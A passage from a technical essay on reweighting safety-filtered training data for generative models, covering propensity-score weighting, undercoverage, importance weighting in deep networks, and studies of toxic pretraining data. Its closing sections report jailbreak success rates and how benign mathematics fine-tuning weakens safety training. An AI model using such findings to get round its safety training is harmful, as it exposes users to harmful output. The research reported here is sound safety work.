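OpenAI calculated its weights with a classifier that told original images from retained ones. With equal numbers of both, a perfect classifier would be certain that every removed image came from the original data. It would give every retained image a probability of

K / (1 + K) = 0.95 / 1.95 ≈ 0.487

The odds are then 0.95 for every retained image, which is the constant weight again. The method produces useful weights only if the classifier can't fully separate the removed images from similar retained ones. This is why OpenAI chose a weak classifier, a linear probe.

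A linear probe combines an image's features into a single score, and images with the same score get the same weight, however different they look. If the probe's probabilities are accurate, that weight is K divided by the share of images with that score that the filters kept. OpenAI's method therefore amounts to post-stratification, with bands of the probe's score as the cells. Nobody had to define the cells by hand, but the weights can't correct a shift in the mix of images within a cell.

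Developers usually choose the most accurate classifier, but here that would make the weights equal again. They need another way to decide how weak the classifier should be, such as OpenAI's check on caption words.

A theorem in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies for causal effects* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) shows that this problem is unavoidable. The theorem concerns medical and social treatments, but it also applies to filters if "treatment" means surviving the filter. If a developer sorts items into cells, the retained and removed items in every cell have the same mix of features only if all items in a cell have the same probability of being kept. With a fixed threshold, that probability is 0 or 1, so each such cell contains only retained or only removed items. Cells that contain both can provide useful weights, but they can't balance every feature.

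A developer doesn't need to balance every feature. Coarse weights could repair almost all the damage if the filter's mistakes within a cell depended only on something unimportant, such as how a website compresses its images. They work badly when the mistakes depend on something the model should learn, such as clothing or setting.

### Women at the beach

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 harmless images of women, 200 of them at the beach. A filter wrongly removes 150 of the beach images and 40 of the others, which leaves 810. Giving each remaining image a weight of 1,000/810 = 1.23 restores the effective number of images of women to 1,000, but beach scenes make up 6% of them instead of 20%.

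Weighting beach images by 4 and all others by 1.05 brings beach scenes back to 20%. But suppose the filter removed exactly the 150 beach images that showed swimwear. The 50 that remain show women in other clothes, and they now count as 200. The table shows what happens if the developer then defines the cells by clothing as well as setting.

| Method | Beach, swimwear | Beach, other clothes | Elsewhere | Beach share |
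|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 150 | 50 | 800 | 20% |
| Retained data, no weights | 0 | 50 | 760 | 6.2% |
| One weight for all women | 0 | 62 | 938 | 6.2% |
| One weight per setting | 0 | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One weight per setting and clothing | 0 | 50 | 800 | 5.9% |

The filter removed all 150 images in the swimwear cell, so the cell's weight would be 150/0, which is undefined. The other beach images get a weight of 1, and the beach share ends up slightly below its unweighted level. Finer cells improve the weights only until a cell is empty. The developer then has to choose between too few beach scenes and too many women on beaches in ordinary clothes.

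C4's blocklist would cause the same problem. A weight of 1/0.58 = 1.72 would restore the number of pages labelled as African American English, but no weight could bring back friendly uses of a reclaimed slur, because the list removed every page that contained it. Weighting would also boost pages that only imitate the dialect, including the corporate social media posts, as much as pages by real speakers.

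### Overlap and data missing at random

Coarse weights rely on two assumptions. One is overlap, which Rosenbaum and Rubin state as

0 < P(treated | x) < 1

Estimating a treatment effect by weighting requires that every kind of person have some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. Weighting filtered data requires only the equivalent of the first condition, that every kind of item in the target have some chance of passing the filter (k(x) > 0). Survey statisticians call a violation of this condition undercoverage.

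The other assumption is that data are missing at random within cells, meaning that the removed items in a cell are like the retained ones. Rubin used this term in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which works out when a statistician can ignore the process that caused data to go missing. According to *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013), researchers have since used the term inconsistently.

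The choice of cells can determine which assumption fails. If the developer records only the setting of each image, overlap holds because some beach images survive. But beach images are not missing at random, because the filter removed the ones with swimwear. If the developer also records clothing, images may be missing at random within each cell, but overlap fails because the swimwear cell is empty.

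This trade-off is common in statistics. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, explain that recording more features makes it more plausible that a researcher has captured everything relevant, but also makes overlap less likely. They proved that if every item has at least probability η of being in each of two groups, no classifier can tell the groups apart with accuracy above 1 − η. If the recorded features include everything a fixed-threshold filter uses, a classifier can separate retained from removed items with 100% accuracy, so η must be zero.

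Overlap is hard to achieve even without the filter's exact score. For example, an equal mix of removed and retained images might be described by 500 unrelated features. For every image to have at least a 10% chance of being in either group, the groups can differ by at most 0.12 standard deviations on the average feature, according to D'Amour and colleagues' formula. The limit is looser if the features are strongly related.

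Wu (2022) warns in *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples* that overlap may seem easy to satisfy but can be "highly problematic". A developer who has kept the removed items can check overlap by looking for cells that contain removed harmless items but no retained ones.

The weighting software won't necessarily reveal an empty cell. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) notes that an item with no chance of selection adds nothing to the Horvitz–Thompson total, because it is never in the sample. The calculation therefore never divides by zero, and it can give a plausible answer that leaves out a whole subject.

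### What statisticians do about a missing group

In *Dealing with undercoverage for non-probability survey samples*, Chen, Li and Wu (2023) distinguish two kinds of undercoverage. In stochastic undercoverage, chance determines which people a survey could reach, and ordinary weighting methods can still work. In deterministic undercoverage, some people have no chance of taking part, such as those without internet access in an online survey. A filter with a fixed threshold likewise gives items above the threshold no chance of being included.

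Suppose that a survey can't reach a share W₁ of the population. If μ₀ is the average answer among the people it can reach and μ₁ the average among the others, then even a perfect estimate of μ₀ misses the population average by

W₁ (μ₀ − μ₁)

This error is small if the missing group is small or similar to the rest. But a developer may care about the missing group itself, and the retained data contain nothing from it.

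Statisticians can trim the target by leaving the missing group out of the population they want to describe. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, suggest dropping people whose probability of treatment is below 0.1 or above 0.9. In data on a job-training programme, their method of choosing the cutoff dropped 2,363 of 2,675 people. They acknowledge that the remaining group is easier to study but not of special interest. For a filter, only the lower limit matters, so a developer would drop from the target any kind of item that the filter kept less than 10% of the time. Unlike capping the weights, this changes what the developer is trying to match. It avoids extreme weights but leaves the dropped subjects as rare as the filter made them.

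Another option is to extrapolate from the people the survey did reach. *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2018) warns that extrapolation relies on belief rather than evidence when some people had no chance of inclusion. Chen, Li and Wu tested several methods on simulated surveys that could not reach the least accessible 40% of people. The methods assumed a straight-line relationship between people's characteristics and their answers. The table shows how far the estimated averages were from the true ones when that assumption was correct and when the relationship was curved.

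| Method | Straight-line relationship | Curved relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the sample | 21.8% | 35.7% |
| Inverse-probability weights | 0.7% | 8.7% |
| Prediction from people's characteristics | 0.4% | 10.6% |
| Extrapolation plus follow-up answers from the missing group | 0.1% | −1.6% |

The straight-line case was easy because the missing people had almost the same average as everyone else. In the curved case, their average was about 5% lower, so by the formula above, leaving them out should cause an error of only about 2%. The error after weighting was much larger, although weighting left almost no bias in the simulation where the survey could reach everyone. A likely reason is that the method wrongly gave the missing people some chance of taking part, which distorted the weights of the people who did. A filter that removes a group completely could likewise distort the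 weights of similar items, as when 50 beach images counted as 200.

A generative model also extrapolates. If it never saw a woman in swimwear, it might still generate one by combining what it learned from pictures of women with what it learned from pictures of men in swimwear. The models in *No Safe Dose* may have produced unsafe images in the same way. A model may therefore still be able to generate a harmless subject that is missing from its data, but reweighting wouldn't be the reason.

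The follow-up method had the least bias in the curved case because it used answers from about 40 people in the missing group. With so few people, its estimates varied so much that it had a larger average squared error than weighting did. Still, *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018) says that correcting for undercoverage requires additional information about the people the survey missed.

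Developers already have this information if they keep the removed items. In the beach example, they could choose 15 of the 150 swimwear images at random, have someone confirm that they are harmless, and put them back with a weight of 10 each. All three kinds of image would then return to their original counts. By Kish's formula, the 825 images would give only as much precision as about 418 equally weighted ones. That is a large loss, but checking and restoring more images would reduce it.

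Statisticians can also calculate how much a missing group could change a result. Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, does this for an experiment with cash grants in northern Uganda. People who received a grant did 337 more hours of vocational training, and weighting the results to match the rest of the region lowered the estimate to 207. But everyone in the experiment had applied for a grant and passed a screening, so it included nobody without the initiative or ability to apply. Huang points out that neither later adjustments nor more measurements can solve this, and instead calculates how large the missing group would have to be, and how differently it would have to respond, to overturn the result.

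An outside auditor of a filtered dataset could more simply calculate bounds on how common a trait was among the harmless images before filtering. Suppose that 30% of the retained images of women show someone smiling, but the filter removed 15% of all harmless images of women. If none of the missing women were smiling, the true share would be 0.85 × 30% = 25.5%. If all of them were, it would be 40.5%. These bounds show how misleading the retained data could be, but they don't show how to train a better model.

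### Which data should the weights match?

The choice of target matters because harmful content is often more common in one group. In its system card for DALL·E 3, OpenAI says that images of women made up a disproportionate share of the sexual images its filters removed. Let h be the share of a group's original images that are harmful, and let k be the share of all its images that the filter keeps. If the filter removes every harmful image, the group's weight is

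1 / k to match the original data, and (1 − h) / k to match only its harmless part

The two targets give the groups the same relative influence only if h is the same in every group. Suppose 10% of the images of women and 2% of the images of men are harmful, and the filter also wrongly removes 10% of the harmless images of women and 5% of the harmless images of men.

| | Women | Men | Women's share |
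|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Harmful, removed | 500 | 100 | |
| Harmless, removed by mistake | 450 | 245 | |
| Retained images | 4,050 | 4,655 | 46.5% |
| Weight to match the original data | 1.23 | 1.07 | 50% |
| Weight to match the harmless data | 1.11 | 1.05 | 47.9% |

OpenAI reweighted the filtered data to match the original data. This is practical because nobody has to decide which removed images were harmless, and it keeps women at half of the images. But it uses harmless images of women to make up for the sexual ones that were removed. Matching only the harmless part of the original data would make up for images the filter removed by mistake, but removing the sexual images would still leave fewer images of women. It would also require people to label a sample of the removed images.

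A developer can combine the two targets by choosing weights that match the original share of women but take the mix of settings and clothing from the harmless images alone. Women would then make up half of the data again, without extra weight on the images that look most like pornography.

### Borderline items

Without such a combination, matching the original data can bring back some of what the filter removed. Suppose the weighting classifier can't tell 1,000 revealing images apart, of which 700 are explicit and 300 are harmless swimwear pictures. The filter removes 695 of the explicit images and 205 of the harmless ones, leaving 5 explicit images and 95 harmless ones.

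To match the original data, the developer gives each of these 100 images a weight of 10. The harmless ones then count as 950, more than three times as many as there were originally. The explicit ones count as 50, as if the filter had caught only 92.9% of the explicit images instead of 99.3%. If the developer matches only the harmless data, the weight is 3 and the explicit images count as 15, as if the filter had caught 97.9% of them.

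There is little evidence on whether this affects a model's output. *No Safe Dose* found that models produced more unsafe images when unsafe images made up a larger share of the training data, and giving the missed images more weight would increase that share. But if the missed images are very rare, even a weight of 10 may have little effect. OpenAI doesn't report whether reweighting made GLIDE produce more explicit material.

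In O'Brien and colleagues' project, flagged documents that a second filter, a classifier, had cleared counted about twice in training. The models' average score on weapons-related questions did not rise. But a weight of 2 is much milder than a weight of 10, and these documents had already passed the second filter.

The items just below the filter's threshold are the best substitutes for the harmless items removed just above it, but they are also the most likely to be harmful items that the filter missed. A developer could cap the weights or apply a stricter filter to the items with the largest weights, but removing items near the threshold worsens the shift that reweighting was meant to repair. Restoring removed items that a person has checked avoids this conflict.

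Developers can also test directly whether reweighting brings back harmful output. OpenAI had an unfiltered model, a filtered one and a reweighted one, so it could have given all three the same requests for explicit images and counted how many each produced.

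## Whether large neural networks respond to weights

Even good weights could have little effect if a model fits its training data perfectly. When the loss on every example is zero, the weighted average is zero for any weights, so changing them doesn't change which solution is best. Large neural networks often have enough parameters to come close to a perfect fit. For classifiers, experiments and proofs show that the weights may then hardly matter.

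### How a classifier outgrows its weights

Take a classifier that sorts images into cats and dogs. It gives each image a score, which is positive for a dog and negative for a cat. The margin z measures how far the score lies on the correct side of zero. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is very close to e⁻ᶻ when z is large. An image with weight w then adds

w e⁻ᶻ = e^−(z − ln w)

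to the total, so weighting an image has the same effect as subtracting ln w from its margin. A weight of 256 subtracts about 5.5. That is a lot if the margin is 6, but very little if it is 100. Once the classifier gets every training image right, it can always reduce the loss further by making all its scores larger. The margins therefore keep growing, and the influence of the weights fades.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) give another explanation in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*. Giving an image a whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating it that many times. With enough training, a linear classifier settles on the boundary farthest from the nearest images on either side, and extra copies of an image don't move that boundary.

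### Cats, dogs and 17 sets of weights

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether this also happens in more realistic networks. They trained a network on 5,000 images of cats and 5,000 of dogs for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. They repeated this with 17 sets of weights, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and from nine random starting points for each set. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but by the end there was no clear relationship between the two.

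On average, 82% of the versions trained with different weights agreed on the label of a test image. Networks trained with the same weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The weights therefore seemed to matter no more than the starting point. The comparison slightly favors this conclusion, because each version's label in the 82% figure was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some of the random variation.

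In another experiment, closer to filtering, they removed many of the images of one class, and the networks labelled more test images as the other class. Extra weight on the remaining images, which should have compensated, had little lasting effect and did not restore the balance. A filter could therefore shift a classifier's decision boundary in a way that weights can't reverse.

Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The effect of the weights again faded as training continued, but with the most extreme weights this took more than 100 epochs, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

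Some training methods preserve part of the weights' effect. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so stops the margins from growing without limit, kept some of it. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, has no such penalty and made no clear difference. In one type of network, the weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs, but only with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain this. They also point out that under L2 regularisation the weights' effect depends on the strength of the penalty, and that nobody knows how to choose the right strength for a given set of weights.

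### What the proofs cover

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that if a linear classifier can separate its training data perfectly, the weights affect how fast it reaches the final boundary but not where that boundary is. Their upper bound on the difference between the current and final boundaries shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. Weights could therefore matter throughout a real training run even if they don't affect the final boundary.

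*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to weights that change during training, as in methods that keep raising the weight of whichever group the model performs worst on. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training without weights.) The simplest case in the paper is a linear model with more parameters than training examples. Each training step changes the parameters by a combination of the training inputs. Weights alter the combination, but only one solution reachable through these steps fits every example exactly.

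Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for very wide neural networks that predict a number. They also found that L2 regularisation makes a real difference only if strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. Both results assume that training continues for a very long time. They acknowledge that stopping early can help on easy tasks, but cite studies of real applications where it brought no significant improvement.

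Wang and colleagues argue that weights lose their effect because of the loss function. They replaced cross-entropy with a loss that falls roughly like 1/z^α for large margins z. A weight of w then has the same effect as dividing the margin by w^(1/α), and this effect doesn't fade as the margins grow. The new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy in tests on images of cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats, and on photographs of celebrities. But language models use cross-entropy to learn how probable each word is, so a loss designed for classifiers isn't an obvious replacement.

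Later work has mostly confirmed that the effect fades. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, a 2025 replication of Byrd and Lipton's study, found that L2 regularisation restored some of the effect only when the training data were balanced. This is discouraging for filtered data, because developers need weights when the data are unbalanced.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why weights help at first. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all these distinctions by about step 70. In a simplified model of the network, they proved that weights let it learn common and rare classes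 at about the same speed, although the final result is the same with or without them.

Filtering can still affect a network that fits its data, because the proofs apply only to weights above zero. *DataFlex* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, describes selection as reweighting with weights of 0 or 1. A weight of zero removes an example from training, so the model no longer has to fit it.

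### Why pretraining is different

Generative models usually can't fit their training data perfectly, because the same input can have several correct outputs. The earlier caption "a singer on stage", for example, could describe a woman or a man. The model's loss is lowest when the probability it gives to women equals their share of the total weight, which was 40% before reweighting and 50% after. More training brings the reweighted model closer to 50%, so the effect of the weights doesn't fade.

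This is consistent with Xu, Ye and Ruan's own theory. They proved that when a linear classifier can't separate part of its data, the weights determine the solution for that part, however long training lasts.

In text, many words can follow a short phrase, but a long passage may appear only once in the training data, with only one continuation. A large enough model could memorise that continuation if it saw the passage often enough. Pretraining usually stops well before this point, because the model sees most documents only once or a few times. Welbl and colleagues' standard model, for example, had a loss of 2.30 on the least toxic pages of C4, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 10% for the correct token.

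The reply is therefore strong for a single pass through a huge dataset, but weaker for many passes through a small one or for long fine-tuning. OpenAI's fine-tuned GLIDE model still responded to the weights, so fine-tuning doesn't always cancel their effect.

### Evidence from data mixtures

Language-model developers often choose how much text to take from each kind of source, and experiments show that this choice affects the finished model. The method closest to classical weighting is DSIR (data selection with importance resampling), which Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*. It estimates a density ratio for each document by comparing how often words and pairs of words appear in the target text and in the available text. To save memory, it sorts these words and pairs into 10,000 groups and counts how often each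 group appears. It then draws documents at random, favoring those with higher ratios.

The researchers used DSIR to select text from the Pile, a large public text collection, that resembled Wikipedia and books. A model trained on this selection scored 2 to 2.5% higher on a set of language-understanding tests than models trained on random text or on text chosen by a common type of quality filter. In another experiment, they gave an existing model extra training on text selected by different methods. Across eight methods, the model tended to perform better when the selected text was closer to the target (a correlation of 0.82).

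Simple word counts also produced slightly better weights than a classifier did. The average score was 83.8 with word counts, 83.2 with a classifier using the same features and 82.6 with random selection. A developer reweighting filtered text may therefore not need a complicated classifier.

DSIR never picks the same document twice, which works well when spare text is plentiful. In the two-dialect example, restoring dialect A to 10% without repeating documents would mean dropping 2,381 of the 8,555 retained dialect B documents, or about 28%.

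*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) reweights whole sources, such as Wikipedia or legal documents, without a target distribution. A developer first trains a small model in the normal way, then trains a second small model while repeatedly raising the weight of the sources on which it lags furthest behind the first. The source weights, averaged over the second run, become the data mixture for a much larger model.

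The researchers used models with 280 million parameters to choose a mixture of the Pile's 22 sources for a model with 8 billion. The composition of the data clearly mattered at this larger size. The model's average accuracy on five tests was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on the standard mixture, and it reached that model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps.

The same experiment also complicates the case against filters, because it shows that cutting a subject's share of the data doesn't always make a model worse at that subject. DoReMi cut the share of abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, from 8.5% to 1.1%. The large model still predicted them better than the standard model did, as it did for all 22 sources. The researchers suggest that learning from one kind of text can improve predictions of another. But the sources it cut still had a lot of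 text left, so the result may not apply to a rare dialect.

### Raising the weight or repeating the document

DoReMi and DSIR change which documents the model is trained on. Weighting the documents' losses instead has the same effect on average, but individual training steps differ.

A model learns from small batches of documents. In the harsher version of the two-dialect example, only 49 of the 8,604 retained documents are harmless A documents, each with a weight of 20. If each batch held 100 documents drawn at random, more than half of the batches would contain no A documents. The others would usually contain one or two, each with about 20 times the influence of a B document. If the developer instead drew documents in proportion to their weights, each batch would contain about ten A documents, each with the same influence as a B document, so the model would learn from dialect A more steadily.

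Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, proved that the two methods are equivalent if every step uses the whole dataset, but that weighting the loss makes the steps noisier when the model learns from random samples. Their measure of this noise is

Σ pᵢ² / qᵢ

where pᵢ is group i's share of the target data and qᵢ its share of the available data. This is the same quantity as the number of documents divided by Kish's effective sample size. In the harsher example, it is about 2.6, compared with 1 for unweighted data.

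They then trained translation models on 56 million English-Czech sentence pairs and only 600,000 English-Romanian pairs. The size of the training steps had a variance of 2.25 with loss weights and 0.62 when they repeated the Romanian pairs instead. The models also learned faster with repetition, although both methods eventually reached the same loss on new sentences. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) gives a similar explanation for why repetition tends to be more stable.

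Heavy repetition can also cause overfitting, where a model gets worse at translating new sentences. In a test with French and Romanian, models that saw the Romanian pairs very often began to overfit on them before they had finished learning French. The researchers therefore tried repeating the rarer languages heavily at first and then returning to the original proportions. Compared with using the original proportions throughout, this raised translation scores by 3.1 points for the rarest languages and lowered them by 0.2 points for the most common.

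Overfitting suggests that a model relies too much on particular examples, but it doesn't show that the model can reproduce them. The study did not measure memorisation directly. Memorisation would be an obvious risk for the 49 A documents, since the model would see each one about 20 times for every pass through the rest of the data. Loss weights avoid this repetition, but neither weighting nor repeating documents adds new text in dialect A.

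DoReMi's small models allow a rough comparison between weighting the loss and resampling the data in language-model pretraining. The second model in each pair used weights in the loss, and the researchers also trained a model of the same size on data resampled with the average of those weights. The table shows the number of sources, out of 22, on which each of these models beat a model trained on the standard mixture.

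| Model size | Weights in the loss | Resampled data |
|---|---|---|
| 280 million parameters | 19 | 22 |
| 1 billion parameters | 0 | 19 |

The researchers suspect that the second method did better because it used resampling. But the models with loss weights were also trained on data drawn equally from all 22 sources, with weights that kept changing, so these differences could explain the gap.

A more recent experiment found a large benefit from weighting the loss. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven times as much general text as mathematics. Doubling the weight of the mathematics, without changing the data, raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.7% to 38.6%, and the score on MMLU from 31.4% to 32.3%.

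They then used an automatic rule to set the weights and trained for longer, on a mixture that also included code. The rule raised the GSM8K score by 14.8 points with 120 billion tokens and by 17.1 points with 240 billion. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small MMLU gain could be chance, but the mathematics gains are probably too large and consistent to be. The GSM8K gain did not shrink with longer training, as it should have if the effect of weights faded in pretraining as it did in Byrd and Lipton's classifiers.

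However, the researchers chose these weights to improve performance, not to correct a shift in the data. A perfect model that could recognise mathematics would not have needed them. The gain probably came from faster learning, as in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's experiment. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) is a closer test of the classical method. It used density ratios to reweight the mathematical problems in a model's pretraining data. The improvement ranged from negligible to small and was largest when the shift was large.

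Some weights can also do harm. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) gave GPT-2 larger weights on tokens with higher losses. Some tokens are always hard to predict, and heavy weights on them late in training mostly added noise. A developer who reweights filtered data should base the weights on what the filter removed rather than on loss, because a high loss doesn't show that a document belongs to a group the filter made rarer.

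Many developers average the loss over tokens, which gives long documents more influence than short ones. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) reduced this effect in a model for text and images by giving a sample with 16 times as many tokens as another only 4 times the total weight. The model's average score on image tasks rose from 61.8 to 62.5. A developer who reweights filtered text must therefore decide whether to restore a group's share of documents or its share of tokens.

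### Testing weights on filtered text

These experiments show that large generative models can respond to changes in the mixture and to weights in the loss, but none tried to undo a safety filter. Li, Zhang and colleagues say they did not evaluate how their weights affect bias or harmful content. OpenAI's test with GLIDE did start from safety-filtered data, but it didn't compare weights in the loss with repetition.

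The tools for a test on text already exist. *ToReMi* (2025), for example, describes a way to give documents different weights by topic during pretraining, and *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) surveys many methods that weight single documents or whole sources. A developer could run the three-way comparison suggested earlier for image models (original data, retained data, and retained data with weights in the loss) on language models, and add a fourth model that sees the retained documents repeated in proportion to the same weights. All four would train on the same number of tokens. For each dialect or subject, the developer could then measure how much of the damage the weights repaired:

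(loss without weights − loss with weights) / (loss without weights − loss of the original model)

If filtering raised the loss on a dialect from 3.50 to 3.60 and the weights lowered it to 3.53, the weights would have reversed 70% of the increase. The developer would also need to count how often each model writes in the dialect or about the subject. Weights might restore that frequency more easily than skill, because skill depends on how many different examples remain.

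The developer should repeat the experiment with a smaller dataset, training on it for about 20 passes so that the total number of tokens stays the same. If Byrd and Lipton's result carries over to language models, the weights should repair less of the damage after many passes than after one. Testing several model sizes would show whether larger models, which can memorise more, lose the benefit sooner. To check for memorisation, the developer could prompt each model with the opening of a heavily weighted document and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word.

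## Whether a model needs harmful examples to handle harm well

Weights also can't replace the harmful text, which the developer removed on purpose. But a model that has seen little harmful text may be worse at recognising it, or harder to train to respond well to it. Rathi and Radford cite an early discussion of this worry in Jeff Wu's 2021 blog post *Filtering vs finetuning*, which is about training an anti-racist language model.

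### Less toxic output, worse detection

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective at different thresholds, with C4's word list, or with an inverse filter that removed the least toxic pages. To measure toxic output, they gave the models prompts that tend to draw it out and scored the results with Perspective. To measure detection, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and tested it on four sets of offensive or hateful text. The table shows the changes relative to a model trained on unfiltered data.

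| What the filter removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Toxicity detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic pages | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Pages scoring above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Pages scoring above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Pages scoring above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Pages scoring above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Pages with a word on C4's list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |

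At a threshold of 0.5, the filter cut toxic output by about a third and lowered detection by less than 2%, a trade-off many developers would accept. The strictest filter lowered detection much more, mostly on the hardest tests. The score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on the last round of DynaHate, a collection of hate speech written to fool classifiers, but only from 91.2 to 89.4 on an easier test. When the researchers filtered the Pile instead, removing about the same share of the data lowered detection by 2.7%.

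The drop in toxic output may look larger than it was, because Perspective was used both to filter the training data and to score the results. The drop in detection could partly come from having less data, since no model was trained on a random 61% of C4 for comparison. But the inverse filter removed more data than the 0.9 threshold did, and detection improved. Scores on unrelated question-answering tasks also rose slightly with the inverse filter and fell slightly with the 0.9 threshold. These differences are small, but they suggest that models learn something from toxic pages that they don't learn from other pages.

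### Adding toxic text on purpose

Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output before any safety training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether training a model on more toxic text makes it easier to make less toxic afterwards. They trained models with about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 5% and 25% of the data, depending on the version, and they trained each version twice.

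Their reasoning starts from how a network stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the network's internal activity, and a network with more concepts than dimensions has to let some directions overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, they define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

An entanglement of 0 means that a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies on the same line as another. Entanglement matters for steering, a method that shifts a model's activity away from an unwanted concept while it writes. If toxicity overlaps by 0.8 with a harmless concept, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the harmless concept's direction. In a tiny network with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, giving a rare concept more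 training data reduced its entanglement towards the average of the others.

To test for entanglement in the language models indirectly, the researchers trained linear probes to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head, one of the model's many small processing units. With 25% 4chan data, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average. That gain is small, but more heads had very accurate probes, which matters because steering acts only on the 30 heads with the most accurate probes.

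The table compares models trained without 4chan data to models trained with 10% 4chan data. Perspective scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. The last column is the loss on ordinary web text, a check on general ability.

| 4chan data | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
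| None | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| None | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| None | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean one, as expected. With steering, it was less toxic at every strength. However, medium and strong steering raised its loss more than the clean model's, so it is fairer to compare models with similar losses. The 4chan model still has an advantage then, but it depends on the prompts. With weak steering, it had a lower loss than the clean model with medium steering, and it was less toxic on ToxiGen but only matched the clean model on Real Toxicity Prompts. The 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering had similar losses, and the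 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts.

How much harmful examples help also depends on the method. After preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, the ToxiGen score was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the model trained with 10% 4chan data. After ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, the scores were 39.3 and 37.6. With strong steering, 46% of 200 jailbreak prompts succeeded against the clean model and 38.5% against the model trained with 4chan data. That difference is 15 prompts and could be chance.

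General ability hardly changed. With the same number of training tokens, MMLU scores ranged from 31.2% with no 4chan data to 32.8% with 20% 4chan data, all within eight points of random guessing. The benefit for steering peaked at about 10% 4chan data and then declined.

This experiment shows that a large dose of toxic text can help later training, but not that the small amount a typical filter removes would help too. Only 0.6% of C4's pages scored 0.5 or more for toxicity in Welbl and colleagues' count, so leaving ordinary toxic pages in would add far less than 10%, and most of them would be milder than 4chan.

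### Rewriting harmful text

A developer might keep the lesson in a harmful text by rewriting it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rewrite the harmful ones. For example, a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why it is painful. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into short educational texts about the ethics of the subject.

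The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different data mixtures and gave them all the same safety training. Afterward, almost no attacks worked on any of the models they compared. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which can weaken safety training even though the data are harmless, and tested them again with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
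|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages scored 0 and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |

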